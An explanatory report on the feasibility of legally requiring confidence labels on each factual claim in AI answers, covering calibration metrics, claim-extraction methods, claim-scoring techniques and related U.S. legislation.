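# Requiring confidence labels on each factual claim in AI answers: is it feasible?

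## What a claim-level confidence label is and what a mandate would demand

A claim-level confidence label is a mark beside a factual statement in an AI answer that shows how likely the statement is to be true. It can be a number, a colour, or a word such as "probable". Chatbots such as ChatGPT answer in running text, and a few paragraphs can contain dozens of factual statements. A mandate would require the provider (the company that develops the system) or the deployer (the organisation that uses it in its own service) to label every one. No jurisdiction appears to have such a law. In November 2026 the governor of New York vetoed a much weaker rule, which would have required one general warning per system.

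### One answer, three ways of labelling it

Suppose someone asks a chatbot about the Eiffel Tower. The table shows the same reply with no label, with one label for the whole answer, and with a label on each claim. A claim here is a statement that can be true or false on its own and that someone can check against evidence.

| Version | What the reader sees |
|---|---|
| No label | The Eiffel Tower opened in Paris in 1889. It is 330 metres tall. Gustave Eiffel drew the first sketch of it. Painters give it a new coat about every seven years. |
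| One label for the answer | The Eiffel Tower opened in Paris in 1889. It is 330 metres tall. Gustave Eiffel drew the first sketch of it. Painters give it a new coat about every seven years. (Confidence: 80%) |
| A label on each claim | The Eiffel Tower opened in Paris in 1889 (98%). It is 330 metres tall (93%). Gustave Eiffel drew the first sketch of it (45%). Painters give it a new coat about every seven years (84%). |

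The percentages are invented, but the error is realistic. Maurice Koechlin, an engineer in Eiffel's company, drew the first sketch, and nothing in the wording of the unlabelled answer distinguishes the false sentence from the others. The single label of 80% is the average of the four claim scores. Readers can tell from it that something may be wrong, but not which claim. Showing the lowest score instead, 45%, would be a stronger warning but still wouldn't identify the claim. *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models* (Abbasli, Wang and Toyoda, 2026) makes the same criticism of answer-level scores: someone who knows only that an answer has a confidence of 0.7 cannot tell which sentence to trust.

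### What these labels are not

An "AI-generated" notice is about where a text came from. Senator Schatz's *AI Labeling Act of 2026*, a U.S. Senate bill, would require disclosures of this kind. Villegas Bravo (2024), in *Demystifying Generative AI Disclosures*, an analysis for the Electronic Privacy Information Center, argues that such notices make audiences wary and leave evidence for later lawsuits. But they do not correct inaccurate information, and they help only readers who already know what sort of errors AI makes and then investigate. The notice would be equally accurate for all four sentences of the Eiffel Tower answer.

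General disclaimers concern accuracy, but they are the same on every answer, whether the answer is flawless or mostly invented. Campbell (2026) reports in *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings* that ChatGPT displays a disclaimer, while X's Grok keeps its warning in the terms of service, away from the screen where people type.

Source links are easier to confuse with confidence labels, because both sit beside individual sentences. A link gives the reader somewhere to check a claim, but it doesn't show how likely the claim is to be true, and the linked page may not support it. *Artificial Intelligence Guardrails for Human Use*, an undated policy statement from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, treats the two separately. It recommends that every AI output identify its sources. For safety-critical uses such as aviation and healthcare, it also recommends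 that the system show its level of confidence in any assessment it makes.

Ordinary users in the study *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) suggested ways to deal with hallucinations, which are fluent statements that the model has made up. One in five wanted consistent citations, 16% wanted clear warnings, and several proposed a confidence score.

### Telling good scores from bad ones

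Each label is based on a confidence score, a number between 0 and 1 that the system assigns to the claim. Calibration and discrimination are two different measures of how good these scores are. Scores are well calibrated if they match how often the claims are true, so that about 80% of claims scored 0.8 are true. Discrimination is how well the scores separate true claims from false ones, regardless of their exact values.

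Ten claims are enough to show how researchers measure both. The scores below are again invented.

| Claim | Score | True? | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra is the capital of Australia | 0.9 | Yes | 0.01 |
| Mozart was born in Salzburg | 0.9 | Yes | 0.01 |
| Water boils at a lower temperature on a high mountain | 0.9 | Yes | 0.01 |
| An adult human usually has 206 bones | 0.9 | Yes | 0.01 |
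| The Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon | 0.9 | No | 0.81 |
| Bananas are, botanically, berries | 0.6 | Yes | 0.16 |
| Venus takes longer to spin once than to orbit the Sun | 0.6 | Yes | 0.16 |
| Bats are blind | 0.6 | No | 0.36 |
| Goldfish forget everything after three seconds | 0.6 | No | 0.36 |
| Napoleon was unusually short for his time | 0.6 | No | 0.36 |

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between score and accuracy after grouping claims by score. Four of the five claims scored 0.9 are true, so accuracy there is 0.8 and the gap is 0.1. Two of the five scored 0.6 are true, so accuracy is 0.4 and the gap is 0.2. Each group holds half the claims, so the ECE is 0.15, where 0 would be perfect.

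The Brier score is the average of the last column. Each entry is the squared difference between a claim's score and its outcome, which is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. The ten entries add up to 2.25, so the Brier score is 0.225. Lower Brier scores are better. Squaring penalizes confident mistakes heavily, and the Great Wall claim alone contributes more than a third of the total.

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures discrimination as the chance that a randomly chosen true claim has a higher score than a randomly chosen false one, with ties counted as half. Six true claims and four false ones make 24 pairs. The true claim scores higher in 12 pairs, ties in 10 and scores lower in 2, so the AUROC is (12 + 5)/24, or about 0.71. Random guessing would give 0.5 and perfect separation would give 1.

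These scores are too high in both groups. Replacing every 0.9 with 0.8 and every 0.6 with 0.4 fixes this, a correction researchers call recalibration. Fitting the correction on the same ten claims is cheating, so in practice researchers fit it on other claims whose truth is already known. The ECE drops to 0 and the Brier score to 0.20. The AUROC doesn't change, because the claims stay in the same order, with the Great Wall claim still ranked above the one about bananas.

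The same split appears in real systems. With Meta's Llama-3.1 model on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, Abbasli and colleagues found that a standard recalibration formula cut the ECE from 0.046 to 0.013 without changing the ranking of the answers. HalluMeasure, a method for detecting false claims, produced the best ranking of the methods they compared on that test but had a poor ECE of 0.242.

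The difference between calibration and discrimination matters a great deal for a mandate, because perfectly calibrated labels can still give readers no hint about which claims to doubt. A model that is right 82% of the time and prints 82% beside every claim is perfectly calibrated, with an ECE of 0, but its AUROC is 0.5, the same as guessing. *Uncertainty as a Form of Transparency* (Bhatt, Antorán and colleagues, 2020) makes the general point that a model can be perfectly calibrated by always predicting the overall rate and still offer no useful predictions.

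The Brier score doesn't reliably reveal the trick either. The constant label has a Brier score of about 0.148, which looks better than the 0.225 in the table, but only because this imaginary model makes fewer mistakes. Brier scores are comparable only on the same claims. A constant 0.6 on the ten claims above would get 0.24, worse than the original scores and clearly worse than the recalibrated ones.

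A statute that required only calibrated labels would therefore allow an AI that is right about 82% of its claims to label every claim 82%. Like a general disclaimer, that label would not help readers tell which claims are more likely to be true.

### Why the idea appeals, and who has proposed it

A language model writes a well-documented date and an invented one in the same even prose. People normally use hesitation to judge how far to trust a speaker, but in a model's prose that cue is missing or misleading. Danny Oppenheimer, a professor quoted in Carnegie Mellon University's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*, thinks that users may therefore be less sceptical than they should be. People who know the technology well are fooled too. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) reports that the New York Times found several made-up or misattributed quotations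 in a book about how AI reshapes reality.

As AI answers become more accurate, errors become rarer but also harder to find by checking. Axios reports that retrieval, in which the system grounds its answer in documents, improves accuracy, though not to 100%. A reader can expect to find an error by checking five claims if one in five is false, but must check fifty if one in fifty is false, and most people will stop long before that. A label that picked out the right few claims would arguably make each check more useful on a good model than on a bad one, though it would also be harder to produce.

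The proposal has no single author. Bhatt and colleagues argued in 2020 that developers should treat uncertainty as a form of transparency, alongside explanations of how a model reaches its output. They were considering predictions, such as whether a patient has breast cancer, rather than paragraphs of text. *Truthful AI* (2021), by Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, came closer to claim-level labels. It suggested that users could ask a system how trustworthy each of its statements is, as part of a wider scheme of truthfulness standards, with bodies to certify systems before release and judge disputed statements afterwards. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) argued that language models need to signal their confidence, and should do so in words, partly by imitating how humans express doubt. Of all these, the HFES statement is worded most like a mandate, and it limits the duty to safety-critical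 systems.

Evans and colleagues also recognised that developers might respond to a rule like this by surrounding every statement with caveats, much as companies have long terms of service that almost every customer ignores. They expected the market to prevent this, since users would find constant caveats irritating and choose systems that used fewer. A duty to label every claim would weaken that check, because no provider could offer an unlabelled product. A vague caveat such as "this may be wrong" is almost never false, but they note that an exact probability can be too low as well as too high. A regulator could therefore, in principle, penalise a provider for understating its confidence in every claim to be safe.

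Some of what an AI system writes does not suit a percentage. Delacroix, Robinson and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Quantification*, accept that "70 percent likelihood of bacterial infection" can be meaningful. They deny that a percentage suits a physician's uncertainty about whether to document possible domestic abuse, because that doubt concerns interpretation and values and more data would not settle it. The same is true of policy advice. The Regulatory Review's *Administrative Law and AI's Overconfidence* describes ChatGPT confidently recommending that the US limit for ozone fall from 70 to 60 parts per billion. A statement of the current limit can carry a confidence label, but nobody could later mark a label on the recommended limit right or wrong. This restricts the scope of labels more than it counts against them, though a reader could easily assume that an unlabelled recommendation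 needs no doubting.

### Whether any law requires it

The New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025) would have required the owner, licensee or operator of a generative AI system to display a clear notice that its outputs may be inaccurate. It would not have required anything specific to individual answers or claims. In Pluribus News' *N.Y. lawmakers pass chatbot disclosure requirement*, the lawyer David Stauss described it as likely to be the first law of its kind in the United States. If he is right, no US state had required even this general warning, and a duty to label each claim would go well beyond it.

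The legislature passed the bill on 9 March 2026 (Troutman Pepper Locke, *New York Legislature Passes GenAI Warning Bill*), and Governor Kathy Hochul vetoed it on 20 November. According to Campbell, she objected that the bill applied to every generative system regardless of context, including for artistic work not meant as fact, and might have conflicted with free-speech protections. Trade groups representing companies including OpenAI and Meta had lobbied against it. The bill's Assembly sponsor, Clyde Vanel, hopes for a compromise next year. No claim-level duty has been found outside the United States either, though the evidence there is thinner.

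### What a workable mandate needs

Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, studied a different kind of disclosure, about the data that developers use to train models, but two of the failures they describe carry over. A rule can require information that does not serve its stated goal. It can also produce the right information and change nothing about what developers do or what the public understands. For confidence labels, avoiding both failures comes down to five conditions:

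1. Software can identify the claims in an answer, consistently enough that a provider and a regulator would draw up much the same list.
2. The system can give each claim a score that is both calibrated and discriminating, on the questions people really ask.
3. Someone can establish whether the claims are true, since without known outcomes there is nothing to compare the scores with.
4. Readers understand the labels and respond usefully, by checking or discounting the doubtful claims and relying on the sound ones.
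5. A regulator can detect breaches.

A law might still be worth having if it only partly succeeded on some of these, for example if readers used the labels only half the time. Complete failure on any one of them would make the law useless. Success under easy conditions also proves little. The method Abbasli and colleagues used to score claims from OpenAI's GPT-4o had an expected calibration error of 0.006 on trivia questions but 0.412 on questions built around common misconceptions.

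Wrong confidence labels would also be harder to detect than breaches of the New York bill. An inspector could have enforced that bill by opening the app and looking for the notice, and each user who did not see one would have counted as a separate violation, at up to $1,000 each. An inspector could check for missing confidence labels in the same way, but not for wrong ones. If a claim labelled 90% turns out to be false, the provider has not necessarily broken any rule, because one in ten such claims should be false. Only a pattern across many claims, which no single user would see, could show a breach.

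## Splitting an answer into claims that can be labelled

To check whether 90% of the claims labelled 90% are true, an auditor needs a list of claims, which running text doesn't provide. The Eiffel Tower answer was easy because each of its four sentences made a single claim. Real answers put several claims in one sentence and mix them with advice, opinion and small talk. Researchers who build automatic fact-checkers have been writing software to extract the claims since at least 2023. But a fact-checker can skip a sentence it can't handle, whereas under a labelling law readers would still see that sentence and wouldn't know why it had no label.

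### From a sentence to a list

*Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) presents Claimify, a Microsoft Research method that processes an answer one sentence at a time in three stages, using a language model at each stage.

In the first stage, selection, the model keeps the parts of a sentence that someone could check and removes the rest. For example, given a sentence about an explosion that spins a neutron star to "mind blowing speeds" of up to 600 rotations per second, it removes "mind blowing" and keeps the rotation rate.

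The next step, disambiguation, is to clarify words whose meaning depends on something outside the sentence. In "They will update the policy next year", a reader needs to know who "they" are, which policy is meant and what the current year is. The model looks for this information in the user's question and the preceding sentences. If it can't find a reading that most readers would share, it discards the sentence.

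Finally, the model splits what is left into claims that each make sense alone, and puts any words it adds from the context in square brackets. If the question was about celebrities' views on the Middle East, "John has called for peace" becomes "John [a celebrity] has called for peace [in the Middle East]".

Splitting a sentence into claims can remove context, and pronouns are the easy case to fix. *CREDENCE* (Tran, Mai and Le, 2026) uses a sentence saying that Albert Einstein published special relativity in 1905 and received a Nobel Prize in 1921. Splitting it at "and" leaves a second claim that begins with "He", so their software flags the pronoun and replaces it with his name. Other missing context is harder to notice. Metropolitansky and Larson imagine a podcast about electric vehicles on which John Smith expresses support for government regulations. The claim "John Smith supports government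 regulations" looks complete, but a fact-checker might find him opposing regulation in healthcare and mark the claim false, although the original sentence was right.

Labelling adds a step that fact-checking can do without, which is to attach each score to the right words on the screen.

### Marie Curie in three claims or five

The sentence "Marie Curie, born in Warsaw in 1867, won two Nobel Prizes and remains the only person to win in two sciences" can be split into claims in different ways. The table shows two of them, with the words each claim comes from.

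| Words on screen | Split into three | Split into five |
|---|---|---|
| born in Warsaw in 1867 | (1) Marie Curie was born in Warsaw in 1867. | (1) Marie Curie was born in Warsaw. (2) Marie Curie was born in 1867. |
| won two Nobel Prizes | (2) Marie Curie won two Nobel Prizes. | (3) Marie Curie won two Nobel Prizes. |
| remains the only person to win in two sciences | (3) Marie Curie is the only person to have won [Nobel Prizes] in two sciences. | (4) Marie Curie won [Nobel Prizes] in two sciences. (5) Nobody else has won [Nobel Prizes] in two sciences. |

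Both splits are defensible. The shorter list is easier to read, but the longer one allows a label to mark only the place of birth as doubtful. Whoever chooses the split can also influence the accuracy score. If the answer had put Curie's birth in Kraków, one claim in three would be false on the first split and one in five on the second, so the same sentence would be either 67% or 80% accurate.

Metropolitansky and Larson point out that splitting a sentence into claims has no clear endpoint. "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban" contains one claim about each state, but also the claims that at least one state has a ban and even that California exists.

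Whether it is true that nobody else has won in two sciences depends on the date. It was true after the 2025 prizes, but the announcements in any later October could make it false. The only sign of this in the answer is the word "remains". A careful splitter would add a date in brackets, and an auditor would have to check the claim as of the day of the answer. A saved chat or screenshot would still show the original label after the claim had become false.

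Two of the five claims are also tied together. Anyone who has won Nobel Prizes in two sciences has won at least two Nobel Prizes, so claim 4 implies claim 3 (reading "two" as "at least two"). Suppose the system scores claim 3 at 95% and claim 4 at 90%. Multiplying them suggests an 85.5% chance that both are true. But whenever claim 4 is true, claim 3 is true as well, so the chance that both are true is simply the chance of claim 4, which is 90%. In symbols:

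P(3 and 4) = P(4) × P(3 given 4) = 0.90 × 1 = 0.90

Multiplying the two separate scores would be correct only if the claims were independent. Claim 4 implies claim 3, so claim 3 cannot be less likely than claim 4. A system that printed 85% beside "won two Nobel Prizes" and 90% beside "won in two sciences" would therefore contradict itself, and scoring each claim separately does not prevent this.

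Displaying the labels alongside the answer is awkward even here, because claims 4 and 5 come from the same few words and that phrase therefore has two scores. The provider could show both scores, the lower one, or the chance that both claims are true, and a reader would need to know which.

A worse problem arises if the splitter changes a claim while extracting it. Huang (2025), in *DecMetrics*, warns that a model can turn a false statement into a true one while rewriting it, for example by correcting a wrong date of birth. This inflates the accuracy figure in a fact-checking study, but it would be more dangerous in a labelled answer. If the text on screen gave Curie's birth year as 1876 and the splitter wrote 1867 in the extracted claim, the reader would see the wrong year with a 98% confidence label beside it.

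### How the main methods differ

FActScore, which Sewon Min and colleagues published in 2023, made this approach popular. It breaks each sentence into the smallest facts it can and checks them against a source such as Wikipedia. It was designed for biographies, where almost every sentence states facts about one named person. VeriScore followed in 2024. It extracts only claims it classes as verifiable, uses the neighbouring sentences for context, and can return no claims for a sentence. Claimify separates these jobs into stages and is stricter about ambiguity. MedScore (Huang, DeLucia and colleagues, 2025) is for medical answers. It keeps conditions such as "if the pain gets worse" attached to the claims they govern, and rewrites advice as checkable statements.

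Metropolitansky and Larson ran four methods on the same 396 answers from Microsoft's Copilot, using the same OpenAI model for each. Besides Claimify and VeriScore, they tested SAFE, which builds on FActScore's prompt, and DnD, which splits sentences and adds context in a single prompt.

| Method | Claims extracted | Sentences with at least one claim | Claims that follow from the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
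| VeriScore | 7,475 | 40% | 99.2% |
| Claimify | 12,533 | 58% | 99.0% |
| SAFE | 24,185 | 99% | 96.6% |
| DnD | 29,036 | 97% | 89.1% |

The longest list has almost four times as many claims as the shortest. Human annotators found a factual claim in 63% of the sentences used to compare the methods, so VeriScore was missing many claims, while SAFE and DnD were finding them in almost every sentence. Claimify agreed with the annotators on 91.8% of sentences. That figure is probably slightly too high, because one of Claimify's two developers was among the three annotators and settled most of their disagreements.

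*Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues, 2026) reports an even wider spread in claim counts with other methods and texts. FActScore's prompt averaged 22.9 claims per input, the paper's own method 8.1, and a method called DyDecomp 1.7.

### Why one check found 81% errors and another almost none

Huang and colleagues took 300 patients' questions from a Reddit forum where verified doctors reply, and had a language model rewrite the doctors' replies to be friendlier and clearer. Two annotators then examined every claim that the methods extracted from three of the rewritten answers.

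| Method | Claims from three answers | Sound claims |
|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 75 | 14 (18.7%) |
| MedScore | 39 | 28 (71.8%) |
| VeriScore | 10 | 9 (90%) |

So 81.3% of the claims FActScore extracted were faulty, though not necessarily false, and some had more than one fault. About 28% could not be checked against any outside source, such as "I spoke to your doctor". 28% made no sense without the rest of the answer, 24% repeated another claim, 23% had lost a condition or qualifier, and 9% added or distorted something. One answer told a patient that the doctor might suggest a specialist if the tests were rare or uncommon. FActScore extracted "The tests are rare", which the answer had not asserted.

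VeriScore reached 90%, but it found no claims in 44 of the 300 answers, even though nearly all of them contained medical information. MedScore's lead over FActScore is less impressive than it looks, because the same team listed the faults and wrote the prompt to avoid them, and because three answers is a very small sample.

Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) report a very different result in *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*, a study mainly about scoring claims. Two of the researchers checked 410 claims from 15 answers by hand. All but one (99.8%) were faithful to the answer, 13 (3.2%) could not be understood on their own, and only three claims were missing.

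Part of the gap comes from what each team counted as an error. Bouchard and colleagues did not count repetition, and their prompt is likely to produce it. One of its worked examples splits a sentence about astronaut Michael Collins into separate claims that he was the Command Module Pilot, that he was the Command Module Pilot for Apollo 11, and that he was the Command Module Pilot for Apollo 11 in 1969. Huang and colleagues would presumably have marked the first two as redundant.

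But definitions can't explain everything, because the two checks overlap. Both teams looked for claims that depend on missing context, and one found 28% while the other found 3.2%. They also both looked for claims that misrepresent the answer, and found 9.3% and 0.2% respectively.

The texts were very different. Bouchard and colleagues used answers to requests for a biography or for facts about chemical elements, scientific laws, nerves and mountains. These answers were mostly plain statements about a named thing, whereas the medical answers were full of reassurance, conditions and instructions. The prompts also differed, because FActScore's gives the model a single sentence, from which it cannot resolve a pronoun such as "they". Bouchard and colleagues' prompt supplies the whole answer and tells the model not to use pronouns as subjects.

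The prompt seems to matter a great deal. On the same three medical answers, MedScore's prompt reduced context-dependent claims to none and distorted ones to one in 39. This is encouraging for a mandate, since prompts are easy to improve. Even so, more than a quarter of MedScore's claims had a fault, and a general chatbot has to answer both sorts of question, sometimes in the same reply.

### Statements that resist splitting

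Metropolitansky and Larson's annotation guidelines exclude opinions, advice, speculation, interpretation and statements too general to check. Many sentences mix such content with checkable claims. From "John, the CEO of Company X, is a notable example of strong leadership", the guidelines keep only the claim that John is the CEO. A label of 99% on that claim is accurate, but a reader could easily think it also applies to the statement about his leadership.

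The methods differ most on advice. Under the Claimify guidelines, "take ibuprofen for your pain" contains no factual claim and would get no label. MedScore's prompt would turn it into a checkable statement that taking ibuprofen helps with pain. MedScore's approach looks better for a mandate, because bad medical advice does more harm than a wrong date. But it can also mislead readers. In the study's second dataset, a collection of old Yahoo answers, one person replied to a question about rapid weight loss by mentioning laxatives and then advising against them. MedScore extracted the claim "Using laxatives is mentioned as a method for weight loss." That claim is almost certainly true, so it would get a high score, which would look like a recommendation to use laxatives.

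Forecasts need a finer distinction than the guidelines make. "AI could lead to advancements in healthcare" is too vague to be wrong, so leaving it unlabelled loses little. A forecast with a date, such as "the central bank will cut rates in March", is well suited to a percentage label, and weather forecasters have published such numbers for decades. The only difficulty is that nobody can check the claim until March.

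Software can lose the causal link when it splits a sentence into claims. "Unemployment fell because the government cut taxes" contains two simpler claims, that unemployment fell and that the government cut taxes. Both may deserve 97% confidence while the causal link deserves 40%, and if the software keeps only the two simpler claims, the doubtful link is left out. To prevent this, Magomere and colleagues require their model to identify any causal, temporal or other relation that the meaning depends on before splitting the sentence, and then preserve it in the claims.

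A splitter can't extract information that an answer leaves out. An answer about a medicine might describe its benefits accurately, omit a dangerous interaction with a common drug, and still receive a high label on every claim. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that checking claims one by one can't measure omissions, and leave the problem to future work. A labelling law would arguably make such omissions more harmful, because a row of high numbers may make the incomplete answer more persuasive.

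Some sentences can be read in two ways. "AI has advanced renewable energy and sustainable agriculture at Company A and Company B" may mean that both companies did both things, or that each did one. Claimify discards such a sentence, even the parts that are clear. It discarded at most 9% of the sentences in the Copilot answers for this reason. A law could reasonably require the provider to rewrite the sentence instead, which would help even readers who ignore the labels.

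### Could a statute define "factual claim"?

A first definition of a claim is easy to write, such as "a statement that someone can check against evidence". The important test is whether two auditors who apply it to the same answer list the same claims.

The best evidence comes from the annotation of the Copilot answers. Three people familiar with language technology used written guidelines with many examples to sort 6,490 sentences by whether they contained a factual claim. The study measured their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Alpha was 0.44 in the first practice round, 0.54 in the second, after discussion, and 0.72 in the main round. On the 82% of sentences where both annotators felt confident, it was 0.86. Krippendorff's rule of thumb is to require 0.8 before drawing firm conclusions, so agreement was good on the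 clear cases and mediocre overall. The annotators were also colleagues who had trained together. Auditors hired by a regulator and by a provider would have opposing interests, so they might agree less.

Their task was also easier than an auditor's would be, because they only had to decide whether a sentence contained at least one factual claim. All three would surely have said yes to the Curie sentence, but their agreement would not have settled whether to count it as three claims or five.

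A more mechanical test uses grammar. The software that Tran and colleagues built treats a claim as still compound if it contains two joined clauses that each have their own subject and verb, an adverbial clause, or a relative clause with its own subject. On a sample of 200 claims, its false-positive rate was 4%, compared with 19% for a simple search for words such as "and" and "because". Two auditors running the same parser would get the same result, but not always a sensible one. Taken literally, the test would pass the whole Curie sentence as a single claim, because its verbs share one subject. It would also flag any claim with a "because" or "if" clause, and a splitter that cuts off those clauses loses the claim's causes and conditions.

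A law could avoid the problem by requiring one label per sentence, since auditors would rarely disagree about the number of sentences. But in the answers that Bouchard and colleagues studied, a sentence held about five claims on average, so each label would hide much of the detail that claim-level labelling is meant to provide.

The more promising approach is probably to keep the definition short and have the regulator publish a reference splitter, with a fixed model, prompt and set of examples, that providers and auditors must both use. Their lists of claims would then differ only by small variations in the model's output. The splitter would still make mistakes, but they would be the same for everyone, and that consistency matters more for comparing providers than getting every split right. The regulator would have to test the splitter on medical, legal and conversational answers before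 relying on it, since one that works almost perfectly on biographies can fail on a doctor's reply.

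## Producing a confidence score for each claim

After software lists the claims in an answer, the system must assign each one a confidence score. Researchers have developed six main ways to do this.

| Method | Where the score comes from | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | How probable the model's own wording was as it wrote | The model's internal probabilities |
| Stated confidence | The number or phrase the model gives when asked | Text only |
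| Agreement | How far fresh answers to the same prompt support the claim | Text only, plus several extra answers |
| Claim as question | Whether the model answers a question about the claim the same way each time | Text only, plus many short extra answers |
| Graph | How closely the claim is connected to fresh answers and their claims | Text only, plus extra answers, all split into claims |
| Document check | Whether retrieved documents support the claim | A search tool and a model that judges the match |

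Access to the model matters because many companies that would have to label answers rent their model from another company. A provider can inspect its own model and could use any of the six methods, but a deployer or regulator usually has only the text. *OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark for hallucination detectors, recommends text-only methods for models that users can query but not inspect.

### Token probabilities

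A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and gives every candidate token a probability before picking one. To score a claim, software finds the tokens that express it and combines their probabilities, often as a geometric mean:

score = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

If a claim has four tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.9, the product is 0.324 and the score, its fourth root, is about 0.75. Perplexity, which research papers often report instead, is 1 divided by this score.

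The weakness is that the 0.5 is ambiguous. The model may have split its probability between two dates, which is a reason for doubt, or just between the words "built" and "constructed". A refinement called claim-conditioned probability is meant to count only the uncertainty about facts, and it helped a little when *IUQ* (Fan, Duan and Xu, 2026) tested these scores on biographies written by five open models. The average AUROC was 0.62 for perplexity and 0.65 for claim-conditioned probability, compared with 0.85 on the same models for agreement, described below.

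Outsiders are also losing access to the probabilities. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude has never returned them and that Google's Gemini stopped with version 3.0 Pro. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 return them only in some configurations, and for at most five candidate tokens, down from 20 with GPT-4o. A law could still require providers to base confidence scores on the probabilities, but a regulator could not reproduce those scores without the provider's help.

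### Stated confidence

The simplest method is to ask the model how confident it is. Bouchard and colleagues gave the model the original question and one claim, and told it to choose one of six phrases, from "No chance (0%)" to "Almost certain (100%)". In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) had the model write a confidence number next to each answer as it produced it. They also tried P(True), a separate request for the probability that a finished answer is correct. Developers can also train a model to attach a confidence score to each claim as it reasons, as in *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026).

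There is no formula here. The model outputs a number v, and the hope is that

v ≈ P(claim is true, given the question and the claim)

A model produces its confidence score in the same way as any other text, so nothing guarantees that the score is accurate. The score also depends on how the request is worded. Meyer and colleagues kept the answers fixed and asked for confidence again with two equivalent prompts, one of which asked for the chance of being wrong. The scores moved by 0.04 to 0.08 on average, and between 4% and 9% of the answers crossed a threshold of 0.8. If a law reserved green labels for claims above 80%, a provider could change the colour of up to one label in eleven by rephrasing a prompt.

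### Agreement across repeated answers

This method relies on the idea that invented details tend to change from one attempt to the next. The system sends the same prompt to the model m more times, with some randomness in the wording. A smaller model then reads each fresh answer y beside the claim s and estimates the probability that the answer entails the claim, meaning that the claim must be true if the answer is. The score is the average:

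score(s) = (1/m) × [P(y₁ entails s) + … + P(yₘ entails s)]

To score the claim that Gustave Eiffel drew the first sketch of his tower, a system might collect five fresh answers. If two credit Eiffel, two credit Koechlin and one doesn't mention a sketch, the entailment probabilities might be 0.95, 0.90, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.05, which average 0.39.

An answer that doesn't mention a claim counts against it, which seems unfair to minor details that are true. An alternative is to average the probability that each answer does not contradict the claim, so that omissions count as agreement. Bouchard and colleagues tried both methods, and counting omissions against the claim ranked claims better for every model and dataset, presumably because a detail that appears in only one answer out of ten is more likely to be invented.

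### Turning the claim into a question

Agreement between repeated answers can overstate confidence in a claim when the model makes a mistake early in an answer. Fan and colleagues describe a model that gets a historical figure's profession wrong in the first sentence of a biography and then invents a career to match. If the model writes the biography again, it can repeat the same false story, which makes the false claims look reliable. But when the model is asked about the person's profession separately, without the biography, its answers vary.

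To use this, a language model turns each claim into a question that doesn't give away the answer, such as "Who drew the first sketch of the Eiffel Tower?" The original model answers it several times in fresh sessions, and the score is the average match between the first answer a₀ and the others:

score(s) = (1/m) × [match(a₀, a₁) + … + match(a₀, aₘ)]

Fan and colleagues also compare the separate answers with the biography. They define a claim's faithfulness as 1 minus the average percentage of contradiction between the two. They then carry doubt about each claim over to later claims, with less weight as the distance grows, because an early mistake can cause errors in everything that follows.

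Many claims are hard to turn into good questions, though. Bouchard and colleagues give the example "Katherine Ryan was an actor." Asking for her profession won't work, because she is also a comedian, writer, presenter and singer, so a model could give five different correct answers and appear unsure. "Was Katherine Ryan an actor?" has one correct answer, but the question reveals it.

### Graphs of claims and answers

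The graph method splits every fresh answer into claims as well, and merges the duplicates. It then draws a network in which a line joins a claim to each answer that entails it. Claims near the centre of the network get high scores. With m answers and n claims, one common measure, closeness centrality, is

closeness(s) = [m + 2(n − 1)] / (sum of distances from s to everything else)

Suppose there are three answers, A, B and C, and three claims. Claim 1 appears in all three answers, claim 2 in A and B, and claim 3 only in C. The numerator is 3 + 2 × 2 = 7.

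| Claim | Distances to A, B, C | Distances to the other claims | Closeness | Share of answers containing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 2, 2 | 7/7 = 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1, 1, 3 | 2, 4 | 7/11 = 0.64 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 3, 3, 1 | 2, 4 | 7/13 = 0.54 | 0.33 |

Simple counting would give the same order. In larger networks the two orders can differ, because a claim scores higher when it appears in answers that share many claims with other answers.

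### How well the text-only methods work

In the most thorough comparison, Bouchard and colleagues gave five models (Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Llama 4 Maverick) 500 requests for biographies and 400 for facts about science and geography. Each model produced an original answer and ten more per request. Gemini 2.5 Flash then graded every factual claim in the original answers against the relevant Wikipedia article. GPT-4o regraded a sample and agreed on 89% to 92% of the claims.

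The table shows the lowest and highest results among the five models for one version of each method. Higher is better for AUROC, and lower is better for ECE.

| Method | AUROC, biographies | AUROC, science and geography | ECE, biographies | ECE, science and geography |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement (entailment) | 0.72–0.79 | 0.67–0.72 | 0.10–0.15 | 0.14–0.17 |
| Graph (closeness) | 0.73–0.80 | 0.66–0.71 | 0.09–0.21 | 0.12–0.21 |
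| Stated confidence | 0.59–0.69 | 0.58–0.65 | 0.09–0.23 | 0.06–0.28 |
| Claim as question | 0.62–0.65 | 0.55–0.59 | 0.17–0.29 | 0.22–0.27 |

The best method in each case had an AUROC between 0.67 and 0.80, depending on the model and dataset. Agreement was always within 0.01 of the best method, so the extra work of building a graph improved the score very little. Stated confidence scored lower than both. Turning claims into questions gave disappointing results for the number of extra answers it requires.

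Scoring whole sentences instead of claims also gave worse results. The best sentence-level method had an AUROC between 0.57 and 0.72, lower than the best claim-level method for every model and dataset. This counts against requiring one label per sentence to make auditing easier.

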